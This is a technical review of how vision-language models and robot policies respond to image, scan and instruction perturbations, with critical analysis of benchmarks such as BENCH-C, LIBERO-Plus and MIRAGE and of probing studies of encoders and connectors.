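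Accuracy was about 20 points higher when the question mentioned the correct relation first. Llama 3.2 was right 98 per cent of the time overall, so the difference came almost entirely from the other two models. Khemlani and colleagues added an irrelevant relation, "inside of", to test whether these models favoured the first relation in the question. Accuracy was then between 69 and 76 per cent for all four versions. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether putting "inside of" first raised or lowered accuracy, but the difference is only three points either way. The cause of the original 20-point difference remains unclear.

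The largest drop in accuracy came when BLIP had to fill in the blank in "The A is to the [blank] of the B". It was right 92 per cent of the time when the correct word was "left", but only 12 per cent of the time when the objects were swapped and the correct word was "right". BLIP apparently wrote "left" for most pictures, whatever they showed. Yet when it had to choose among four complete sentences, it picked one containing "left" only 7 per cent of the time. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) warns that multiple-choice and yes-or-no formats may let a model answer from habits about the format without using the image, and BLIP's answers are consistent with that.

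Negation also caused trouble for the better models. When asked to pick a correct description from four options, two of which were correct, Llama 3.2 succeeded on 86 per cent of images and Idefics2 on 84 per cent. When asked to pick one that did not hold, they scored 44 and 43 per cent, worse than guessing. When a written description replaced the picture, they scored 85 and 86 per cent on the same negative question. Both models could therefore handle the negation and could usually read the picture, but they often failed when a question required them to do the two together.

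All three models are small and old by 2026 standards, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Brain scans in a different order

More recent models, including commercial ones, also change their answers when only the presentation changes. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, gave four models brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half the patients had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that had spread there from elsewhere. The two can look very similar, but tissue tests had confirmed every diagnosis.

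Each scan is a stack of images, typically about 20 slices through the head. The models saw either a T1CE scan, in which an injected contrast agent highlights the tumour, or a T2 scan, which shows swelling well. They could answer "unsure". Khoramfar and colleagues reversed the slices, shuffled them, or moved those showing the tumour to the beginning or the end. They also changed the text in two ways, by swapping the order of the two diagnoses and by paraphrasing the prompt.

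The table gives flip rates for three of the six changes. A flip rate here is the percentage of patients for whom a model's answer changed. The last column shows how often each model still gave a diagnosis after the researchers removed every slice that showed tumour or swelling.

| Model and scan | Accuracy | Flips, slices reversed | Flips, diagnoses swapped | Flips, prompt reworded | Diagnosis without tumour slices |
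|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T1CE | 80.0 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 63.3 | 21.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4, T1CE | 72.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 52.2 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T1CE | 60.0 | 7.8 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 45.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| MedGemma-27B, T1CE | 63.6 | 23.9 | 59.1 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
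| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 67.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

MedGemma was the least stable of the four models, and the only one its developers had adapted to medicine. Naming metastasis before glioblastoma changed its answer for 61 of the 90 patients on T2 scans. Picking one of the three possible answers at random each time would change about as many.

The other three models had flip rates between 3 and 28 per cent across all six changes. The lowest rates represent very few patients; 3.3 per cent is only three. Khoramfar and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Commercial services can still give different answers to identical requests, however, so a few flips might have happened without any perturbation. Flips were mostly more common on T2 scans, where the models were less accurate. GPT-5.4 was right about only 57 per cent of the T2 cases it diagnosed,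 little better than a coin toss. A model that is close to guessing may change its answer after almost any perturbation, so its flip rate partly reflects the difficulty of the case.

When the tumour slices are removed, the right response is "unsure", but Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave a diagnosis for 58.9 per cent of T1CE scans. Shuffling the slices of the complete T1CE scans had changed its answer for only three patients, but that stability was not evidence that it would answer only when the images showed a tumour. It must have used the complete images to some extent, because it could not have reached 80 per cent accuracy on two equally common diagnoses by guessing. A likely explanation is that it uses the tumour when it can and guesses when it can't.

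### Seven changes to a robot's task

VLMs are also the basis of many robot policies, the models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies, including several variants of OpenVLA, in LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks. On the original tasks, the policies' success rates ranged from 76.5 to 97.6 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell under each of seven kinds of change.

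| Change | What the researchers altered | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Position, distance and angle | 62.1 | 19.1–90.9 |
| Robot's starting state | Initial joint positions of the arm | 60.1 | 44.9–87.6 |
| Image noise | Blur and fog | 39.8 | 9.7–70.3 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 29.7 | 15.2–60.9 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 29.6 | 6.0–72.1 |
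| Instruction | Rewording by a language model | 25.3 | 14.0–49.7 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 23.1 | 2.8–64.6 |

The strengths of these changes are not comparable. Fei and colleagues call the perturbations modest, but some moved the camera as much as 75 degrees around the scene. The policies also differed in equipment. OpenVLA-OFT lost 37.4 points under camera changes when it had a second camera on the robot's wrist, and 78.5 points without one.

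The rewording was sometimes severe. One rewrite of an instruction to push a plate to the front of the stove replaced "the stove" with "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment" and omitted the word "front". Yet changed instructions caused the second-smallest average drop in performance. Fei and colleagues suspected that the policies were making little use of the instructions, and ran two further tests.

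When the instruction was left blank, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded almost as often as before on the LIBERO-Object tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and recordings show that the robot usually went for the original object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports similar behaviour. A policy given "xxx" as its instruction still put the salad dressing in the basket, and when the researchers removed the dressing, the robot reached for where it usually stood.

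These tests show that policies can ignore instructions, but Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that almost all of them do, because an input with no influence could not cause an average loss of 25 points. How much a policy uses the instruction also depends on whether the scene alone reveals the task. In LIBERO-Object, the objects on the table differ from task to task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene and differ only in their instructions. When *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", a version of the policy $\pi_0$ succeeded on 96.2 per cent of attempts in LIBERO-Object and 5.4 per cent in LIBERO-Goal.

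This contrast is hard to reconcile with a result from Fei and colleagues, who tested all four of LIBERO's task sets and report that a blank instruction significantly lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success only on the set of long tasks. But *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* found that, without a readable instruction, the same policy performed one default task in LIBERO-Goal, such as turning on the stove.

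Paraphrases matter more when the policy needs the instruction. LIBERO-Para, a later test, rewords the LIBERO-Goal instructions in 4,092 ways, and *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) notes that this can lower success substantially. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), newer policies had success rates of 51.2 to 82.2 per cent on LIBERO-Para. OpenPI had the best average on LIBERO-Plus, at 85.3 per cent, but ranked fourth on LIBERO-Para.

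### Two changes at once

A robot may face a moved camera and a new starting position together. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of how the two changes interact simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

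The measure of how two changes interact is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time with no changes, 59.7 per cent with a changed camera and 37.2 per cent with a changed starting state, so if the two effects were independent, it would succeed about 23 per cent of the time with both changes. A negative value means that the model succeeds less often than independent effects would predict, and Fei and colleagues report consistently negative values.

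Whether a result is worse than expected, however, depends on how the expected result is calculated. If the two losses in this example were added together, the expected success rate would be zero, and any success would look better than expected. Fei and colleagues also left reworded instructions out of the tests because they thought a policy's weak use of language would make those scores misleading.

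### When stability means that a model ignores an input

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared two robot policies under four changes to the instruction: a paraphrase, an instruction for a different task, random words and no instruction. ACT, a small policy that receives the instruction as a CLIP embedding, performed almost equally well under all four. Paraphrasing lowered its success rate by 0.3 points with one robot arm and 0.6 with two. For $\pi_{0.5}$, a much larger policy with extensive prior training, paraphrasing lowered the success rate by 19.2 and 24.0 points.

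ACT did equally well when given the instruction for another task. Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores language altogether, and the result is hard to explain otherwise. Yet a measure of stability alone would rate ACT as far more robust to language. ACT also had the higher success rate on the unchanged two-arm tasks, 44.5 per cent compared with 12.6, so the problem could not be detected from its ordinary score either.

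A policy that ignores its instruction will do the same thing after a paraphrase, just as a policy that understands the instruction should. A paraphrase test therefore needs a companion test in which the goal and the correct response change, since only a policy that understands its instruction should then act differently. VisualFLIP's edited image pairs provide the equivalent check for images.

An early study of video models, *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), tested five models that find the video clip matching a caption. It used 90 changes to the video, 35 to the text and 66 combinations of the two. Its relative robustness score is the retrieval score on perturbed data divided by the score on clean data.

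On one of the two datasets Schiappa and colleagues used, average scores for image noise ranged from 0.22 to 0.81. For changes to timing, such as playing frames in a jumbled order, scores ranged from 0.88 to 1.03, which means little or no loss in performance. They concluded that the models rely more on objects and scenes than on motion. The captions may also have made motion unnecessary, since a model can find a clip of someone chopping onions by recognizing the onions.

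Schiappa and colleagues' main result was that perturbing the video did more harm than perturbing the text. The averages in LIBERO-Plus mostly show the same pattern, but LIBERO-Para shows that rewording can considerably reduce performance when the picture does not reveal the task. Schiappa and colleagues' text changes are also a poor guide to the effect of paraphrasing because some changed the meaning, for example by deleting every noun or changing the gender of the people in a caption.

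## What does a change in accuracy hide?

A change in accuracy is a net figure and can hide many changed answers. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open VLMs on 849 multiple-choice questions about damaged images. One model, Falcon2-VLM, became 0.4 points more accurate under the mildest elastic distortion. Of its answers, 69 went from wrong to right and 66 from right to wrong, so the distortion changed whether the model was right on 16 per cent of the questions.

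An answer can also stay the same while the model's preference for it weakens. *Seeing without Looking* reports tests on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Blacking out the object's exact outline lowered the share of "yes" answers from 99 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 97 to 80 per cent for InternVL3-8B. The margin between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" shrank in many more cases than the answer changed. A black shape can still look like a baseball glove, so some of the remaining "yes" answers may be reasonable. But six models also said "yes" to between 27 and 63 per cent of pictures in which an image editor had replaced the object with an unrelated one, so some of their correct answers about the original pictures probably came from the surrounding scene. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) finds that text printed over an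 image can move a model's internal vectors almost as far as a different image would, without changing the answer.

### How BENCH-C selects its questions

Sui and colleagues first posted their test, BENCH-C, in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. They argue that most questions in earlier tests get the same answer from every model whatever happens to the image, which makes the differences between models look smaller.

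They began with a pool of 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks, covering charts, documents, street scenes and spatial puzzles, among other things. Three small models then answered the questions under 19 corruptions at five severities each. For one model and one corruption, let $\pi_k$ be the share of the five answers that chose option $k$, out of $K$ options. The inconsistency of the answers is

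$$G = \frac{1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2}{1-1/K}$$

Five identical answers give an inconsistency of 0. On a question with four options, the answers A, A, A, B, B give 0.64. Sui and colleagues averaged inconsistency over the corruptions and the three models, and dropped every question whose average was zero. They ranked the rest by inconsistency and by how much each question's image and text differed from those already chosen. They kept the 849 questions that scored above average in this ranking, which gave 80,655 damaged images.

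Because of this selection, BENCH-C separates models well but is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose in ordinary use. The 13 models' average losses, weighted toward the most reactive questions, ranged from 4.0 to 11.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost the most, but if it had lost nothing on the discarded questions, its loss over the whole pool would have been only about 2.4 points. Sui and colleagues say they did not aim for difficult questions, but the set probably contains many on which small models guess, because guesses change easily.

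### Measuring the options that a model did not choose

A model that answers a multiple-choice question gives each option a probability, and accuracy depends only on which option comes top. BENCH-C uses the whole distribution. Its measure of uncertainty is the normalised entropy

$$S = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. The entropy shift, $\Delta S$, is the value for the damaged image minus the value for the clean one. The gap between confidence and correctness is

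$$C = \big|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer is correct}] - \max_k p_k\,\big|$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence-correctness shift, $\Delta C$, is again the damaged value minus the clean one.

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. On the clean image, the model gives the options probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. On the damaged image, it gives them 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The model answers A both times, so accuracy is unchanged. But normalised entropy rises by about 0.50, from 0.42 to 0.92, and the gap between confidence and correctness rises by 0.45, from 0.15 to 0.60.

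The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines the two shifts. With $[x]_+$ meaning $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

Higher scores are better. The middle term lowers the score when the model becomes more confident but its confidence matches its correctness less well. The last term lowers the score when the model becomes less confident even though that match has improved. The table applies the formula to the example and to three other changes between distributions of the same two shapes. The labels come from Sui and colleagues.

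| Change in the answer | Label | $\Delta S$ | $\Delta C$ | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 0.85, then right at 0.40 | Degraded | +0.50 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Right at 0.40, then wrong at 0.85 | Overconfident | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.37 |
| Wrong at 0.85, then wrong at 0.40 | Hesitant | +0.50 | −0.45 | +0.23 |
| Right at 0.40, then right at 0.85 | Stable | −0.50 | −0.45 | +0.45 |

The score does not rank outcomes by how harmful they would be. A model that keeps the right answer but with lower confidence scores −0.45, which is worse than the −0.37 for a model that switches to a wrong answer with high confidence, even though most users would prefer the first outcome.

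Lower confidence is sometimes appropriate. If fog hides part of a sign, a good model should give its reading of the sign a lower probability. A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, so that 85 per cent of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.85 are right. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average gap $C$ is 0.26 at a confidence of 0.85 and 0.48 at a confidence of 0.40. Its RAS would therefore fall as worse images lowered its confidence, even though its probabilities stayed perfectly calibrated.

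### What the extra scores add

RAS adds little to the accuracy drop for comparing whole models, because the two measures rank models in nearly the same order. In Sui and colleagues' full results, eight of the 13 models have the same rank on both measures, no model moves by more than two places, and the rank correlation is 0.96. Sui and colleagues nevertheless call the measures "not highly consistent", citing Falcon2-VLM, which lost less accuracy than mPLUG-Owl3 (4.0 points against 4.9) but had a worse RAS (−0.067 against −0.059).

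This is partly because many models put nearly all the probability on one option whether they are right or wrong. Gemma 3 answered only 42.8 per cent of the clean questions correctly, yet its normalised entropy was 0.079. If a model is always certain, its gap $C$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average gap equals its error rate. Gemma's average gap of 0.567 was close to its error rate of 0.572. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a confidence of about 0.999 for almost every answer on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. Option scores like these are not calibrated probabilities, so 0.85 from one model need not mean the same as 0.85 from another.

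A measure that uses only the order of the confidence scores avoids some of this difficulty. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) calculates the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose scores are all too high can still do well on this measure, as long as its right answers score higher than its wrong ones. A warning signal would be useful because a small drop in accuracy may give little sign of a coming collapse. In the same study, as low light became more severe, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL on four-option questions fell from 99 to 92 per cent and then to 22 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

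The option scores are more informative about single questions than about whole models. Under the strongest snow, mPLUG-Owl3 kept the same answer to many questions, but the RAS values for those questions ranged from −0.128 to +0.071. Sui and colleagues also separated the questions by whether each model had answered the clean version correctly. Idefics3 was among the models whose correct answers were harmed most, but its RAS on the questions it had got wrong was positive under every corruption. They attribute this improvement to unstable internal representations. A simpler explanation follows from the formula. Idefics3 was nearly certain of most of its answers, so the gap for a wrong answer was already close to 1 and could shrink but hardly grow.

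In the revised version, Sui and colleagues also follow each answer through the severities to separate temporary changes from persistent ones. An average over severities can't make this distinction, because a model that is wrong only at the second of five severities gets the same score as one that is wrong only at the fifth. The error at the second severity disappeared under heavier damage, so the milder image must still have contained the information needed for the right answer. A near-tie between two options is a more likely cause. The error at the fifth severity may well be due to lost information.

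Tracking the answers also shows that models with similar overall scores can differ in how often damage causes a harmful sequence of answers, or in how much their option probabilities worsen when it does. Falcon2's probabilities changed little when damage corrected its answers, so those corrections look more like small shifts between options with similar probabilities than better perception.

### When mild damage seems to help

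At the mildest severity, accuracy rose in 28 of the 247 combinations of model and corruption in BENCH-C. Sui and colleagues argue that these gains are mostly illusory. They classify 11 of the 28 as degraded and nine as overconfident, and RAS was negative in all of them.

The negative scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two penalty terms can lower RAS but never raise it. Suppose a model's answer to one question changes from right with 0.40 confidence to wrong with 0.85 confidence, and its answer to another makes the reverse change. Average accuracy, entropy and the confidence-correctness gap all stay the same, but the average RAS is about −0.12. In eight of the 28 cases, the average gap between confidence and correctness narrowed.

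The number of changed answers supports their conclusion better. The largest gain was 1.3 points, with a standard error of about one point. It came from Falcon2 under a mild change of brightness, where 40 answers became right and 29 became wrong. None of the 28 gains, taken alone, can be distinguished from chance. The three models that were most accurate on clean images had no gains.

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) had already reported such gains, and explained them differently, in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested three small open models on images from several benchmarks, damaged with noise, two kinds of blur, snow or fog. The damage made all three models less accurate at reading text in images. Defocus blur, for example, lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 77.9 to 54.2 per cent. But on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with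 figures, all five kinds of damage raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score, by an average of 1.1 points, and fog raised LLaVA-1.6's score from 26.5 to 30.7. Xing and colleagues call this the visual quality paradox.

They suggest that damage suppresses irrelevant detail and helps a model focus on the parts of the image that matter. As evidence, they measured how widely LLaVA-1.5 spread its attention over the images in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Attention, the weighting that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the answer, generally became more concentrated as damage increased.

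But LLaVA-1.5 did not gain overall on the ScienceQA questions with images. Noise and blur raised its accuracy by up to 0.7 points, while snow and fog lowered it by 1.4 and 1.3. If attention became more concentrated in both cases, concentration can't explain why accuracy rose in one and fell in the other. A direct test would be to make attention equally concentrated when the model sees clean images and check whether accuracy rises.

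Instability explains the overall pattern more simply. When a model has many wrong answers and weak preferences between options, a small disturbance could correct some of those answers by luck. This fits the results of Xing and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.6 per cent on clean MathVista images, more than twice the score of either LLaVA model, and did not gain from damage on any benchmark. LLaVA-1.6's 4.2-point gain under fog is harder to attribute to luck, though it is the largest of 15 comparisons on MathVista and has no reported margin of error. The two explanations could also both be true. Sui and colleagues suggest that spatter, which raised the accuracy of five models, may hide distracting textures.

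### Right answers without an image

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, measured how much accuracy commercial models keep when given only the text. It tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from six benchmarks, three medical or biological and three general. Each model answered the questions with the images or video frames and again without them. The prompt was the same in both conditions and did not mention that anything was missing.

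Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with images, ranging from 60 to 99 per cent across benchmarks. The table gives accuracy with and without images for three of the models, calculated from the question counts that Asadi and colleagues report for a later experiment.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic problems) | 76.0 / 47.9 | 68.0 / 49.6 | 81.0 / 44.6 |
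| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5 / 43.9 | 65.9 / 49.2 | 77.8 / 37.9 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5 / 43.8 | 63.5 / 44.9 | 68.8 / 32.1 |

Asadi and colleagues state that, without images, every model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark. These counts contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro, which kept slightly less than half on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. The counts may come from a separate run.

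The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images also includes lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, a model that scored 75 per cent with images would keep two thirds of that score by guessing at random. A high share also does not mean that a model ignores images when it has them. For example, GPT-5.1 had a visual gain, the number of points that the clean image adds, of 28 on MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images.

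The rest of the accuracy may come from questions that need only general knowledge, questions that were in the model's training data, or patterns in the questions that no person has noticed. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the commercial models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than ten per cent on average. Many of the answers can therefore be predicted from the wording of the questions, but the commercial models lacked this special training and may not have learned the same patterns.

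The measured share also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They infer that a model works differently when it assumes an image is present. Whatever the reason, testers who tell a model that the image is missing may underestimate how much it can answer from the text, and so overestimate its visual gain.

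Other benchmarks depend much more on their images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40 to 69 per cent of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5 to 9 per cent without it. *Seeing without Looking* reports that seven open models fell almost to chance without images on POPE and two other benchmarks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that images added 1.2 to 77.3 points of accuracy, depending on the domain. The Stanford result therefore depends on the particular benchmarks as much as on the models.

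Removing the questions that models answer correctly without images also removes questions they guessed by luck, and it distorts the scores on the rest. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without an image, which left only about a quarter of each benchmark. With five options per question, three models guessing independently would remove 49 per cent of the questions by luck. Even with the images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five options, probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn that these scores are only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

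### Which questions can reveal a visual failure?

If a model can answer a question from the text alone, a correct answer doesn't show that it could still use the damaged image. For example, if GPT-5.1 responded to a ruined image on MMMU-Pro as it does to a missing one, it would lose 28 points but still score 48 per cent.

Such an answer also does not help explain a visual failure. If the model did not use the image, its answer does not depend on whether the encoder kept the relevant detail. Comparing this question with others, or repairing the image, would therefore not show how the model lost visual information.

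Testers can find the informative questions by asking the model each one with the clean image, with the damaged image and with no image. The table shows the four possible results when the model answers correctly with the clean image.

| Damaged image | No image | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The text was enough, so the result is no evidence about vision |
| Right | Wrong | The model could still use what it needed from the image |
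| Wrong | Wrong | The model lost visual information that it needed |
| Wrong | Right | The damaged image misled the model |

A question that a model can answer without the image can therefore show that a damaged image harms the model's performance, but only if the damage turns a right answer into a wrong one. Lucky guesses will put some questions in the wrong row, especially on yes-or-no tests, so each version of a question needs several runs, with the options in different orders. Researchers looking for the component that lost the information can then concentrate on questions that the model consistently answers correctly with the clean image but incorrectly both with the damaged image and with no image.

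## Which part of the model fails?

Researchers use two main tools, probes and interventions, to find where a model loses the visual information it needs. A probe is a small classifier trained on the vectors at one stage of the model, for example to name the object in the picture. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the rest of the model may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the vectors at one stage and measure how the answer changes. This tests what the model uses, but the changed vectors may be unlike any that a real picture would produce.

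### Do distorted patches confuse the vision encoder?

Glass blur and elastic distortion reduce models' accuracy much more than darkening or compression does. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that this is because of how the encoder processes patches. It is trained on patches in which neighbouring pixels fit together normally. If a distortion moves pixels, or resampling adds interpolated ones, the patch embeddings may no longer match those the later layers were trained on. Noise, compression and changes in brightness leave most details in place, so the encoder can still extract coherent features.

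The arithmetic of the first layer makes this plausible. An encoder of this kind typically multiplies the pixel values $x$ of each patch by a fixed matrix $W$ to get an embedding $Wx$. Darkening the picture changes every patch in much the same way. Random noise $n$ adds $Wn$, a sum of hundreds of unrelated errors that partly cancel out. Glass blur moves pixels to other positions in the patch or into the next patch, so different weights apply to them.

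As their only further evidence for this hypothesis, Saxena and colleagues report that spatial changes turned more right answers into wrong ones on MMBench than changes to brightness or colour did. This result again measures the harm, and it would be the same whether or not patches were the cause.

Results for CLIP only partly fit the hypothesis. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) tested a CLIP model with a patch-based encoder on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The model classified 25.3 per cent of images correctly under glass blur and 30.3 per cent under elastic distortion. Its accuracy was similarly low under Gaussian noise, at 27.4 per cent, although such noise should be fairly harmless according to the hypothesis. Accuracy under pixelation was 53.5 per cent. The two studies set severity differently, so these figures don't refute the hypothesis. A better test would apply the same changes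 to encoders that don't cut images into patches, such as convolutional networks. If those encoders lost as much accuracy under glass blur, patches would be an unlikely explanation.

### Damaged images become harder to tell apart

Bao and colleagues were mainly interested in how far apart CLIP's image embeddings lie. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, scaled to length 1, $\bar z$ the average over all images, and $\bar z_c$ the average over the $N_c$ images in class $c$. With $C$ classes, the variances between and within classes are

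$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|^2 \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\in c}\|z_i-\bar z_c\|^2$$

The first is large if the average cat is far from the average truck, and the second is large if pictures of cats differ a lot from one another. A classifier should do best when the first is large and the second is small.

Bao and colleagues calculated both variances for CIFAR-100-C, which has the same corruptions and number of severities as ImageNet-C but uses small photographs from 100 classes. As severity rose, both variances fell under every corruption. They call this embedding variance collapse, meaning that CLIP's embeddings of corrupted pictures become more alike, whether or not the pictures show the same kind of thing. Across the 75 corrupted settings and the clean one, the correlation between accuracy and between-class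 variance was 0.98.

That correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems. Accuracy also had a correlation of 0.86 with within-class variance, even though tighter classes should make classification easier. More severe perturbations lower accuracy and both variances, so all three would move together even if neither variance affected accuracy. Between-class variance is also close to being a measure of classification success, because its calculation uses the true classes to measure how well the embeddings separate them.

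To explain why both variances fall, Bao and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two classes. Each image's vector has four parts. One identifies the class and has squared length $\|\mu\|^2$. The second contains $d_{\text{irr}}$ irrelevant features, such as the background. The damage adds a shift $\delta$, the same for every image, and $d_{\text{noise}}$ features of random noise, and severity $s$ multiplies both. Once every vector has been rescaled to length 1, the variances in a large sample approach

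$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{D} \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{d_{\text{irr}}+s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}{D}$$

$$D = \|\mu\|^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\|\delta\|^2+s^2 d_{\text{noise}}$$

For example, suppose $\|\mu\|^2=2$, $d_{\text{irr}}=6$, $\|\delta\|^2=6$ and $d_{\text{noise}}=2$. Without damage, the variance is 0.25 between classes and 0.75 within them. At severity 1, these fall to 0.125 and 0.5, because the shared shift takes up part of a vector whose total length is fixed. If the damage added only noise, the variance between classes would still fall, to 0.2, but the variance within them would rise to 0.8. The observed fall in both suggests that corruption adds something common to all the images, as a layer of fog might. Bao and colleagues conclude that the encoder records the corruption itself in the embedding, which dilutes the information about the class. However, their proof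 assumes that the damage reaches the embedding in this form, and does not model the layers that produce the embedding.

The collapse also does not necessarily cause errors. Shrinking the class part of an embedding does not change which category name that part matches best. The shared shift can change the predicted name only if it matches some names better than others, and the noise can change it by chance.

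Bao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They adjusted the encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale its vectors, to push apart the groups of images that CLIP had assigned to different classes. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity rose from 35.8 to 44.1 per cent. Between-class variance also rose in the four types of corruption they show, even when they calculated it with the true classes. But their method also moves each category's text embedding towards the images that CLIP assigns to it, and some of the gain may come from that.

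*Uniformity First* (2025) tested whether better category descriptions could recover the accuracy CLIP loses on ImageNet-C. It tried a plain description, an average over 80 descriptions, and descriptions that mentioned the corruption. These simple changes did not recover the lost accuracy, which suggests that the problem lies in the image embedding.

Both studies concern models that classify each image from a single vector, whereas the language model in a generative VLM usually receives many vectors per image. A single summary vector could lose the difference between two road signs even if the patch vectors still contain it, so variance collapse in CLIP does not show that a generative VLM has lost the same information.

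### Does the connector lose the object?

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for failures in the encoder, the connector and the language model. It tested 21 models on changes to an object's position, size, orientation and background, rather than on blur or noise. The models had to name an object from one of 90 classes in one task, and say which of eight directions an arrow pointed in the other. GPT-4o correctly named 27 to 32 per cent of the objects, depending on the kind of change, and most of the open models named fewer than 20 per cent.

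Fan and colleagues compared the encoder and connector by training linear probes on the vectors before and after the connector. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of a vector's components. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, for five of the seven models compared.

| Model | Object, before | Object, after | Direction, before | Direction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.2 | 3.2 | 82.6 | 11.7 |
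| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.6 | 14.1 | 91.2 | 20.7 |
| InternVL | 22.1 | 13.2 | 96.4 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.2 | 11.9 | 100 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.6 | 65.9 | 100 | 100 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that most connectors lose information irrecoverably, but their results for LLaVA-1.5 make that unlikely. The probe identified 11.7 per cent of the arrows' directions from the connector's output, about what guessing would achieve, but the complete model got between 40 and 51 per cent right in the main tests. The language model receives information about the picture only through the connector's output, so that output must still have contained the direction in a form that a linear probe could not read. The rise for Qwen2-VL has a similar explanation. Its connector receives the picture only through the encoder, so it can't add information about the picture, but it can make the existing information easier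 for a linear probe to read.

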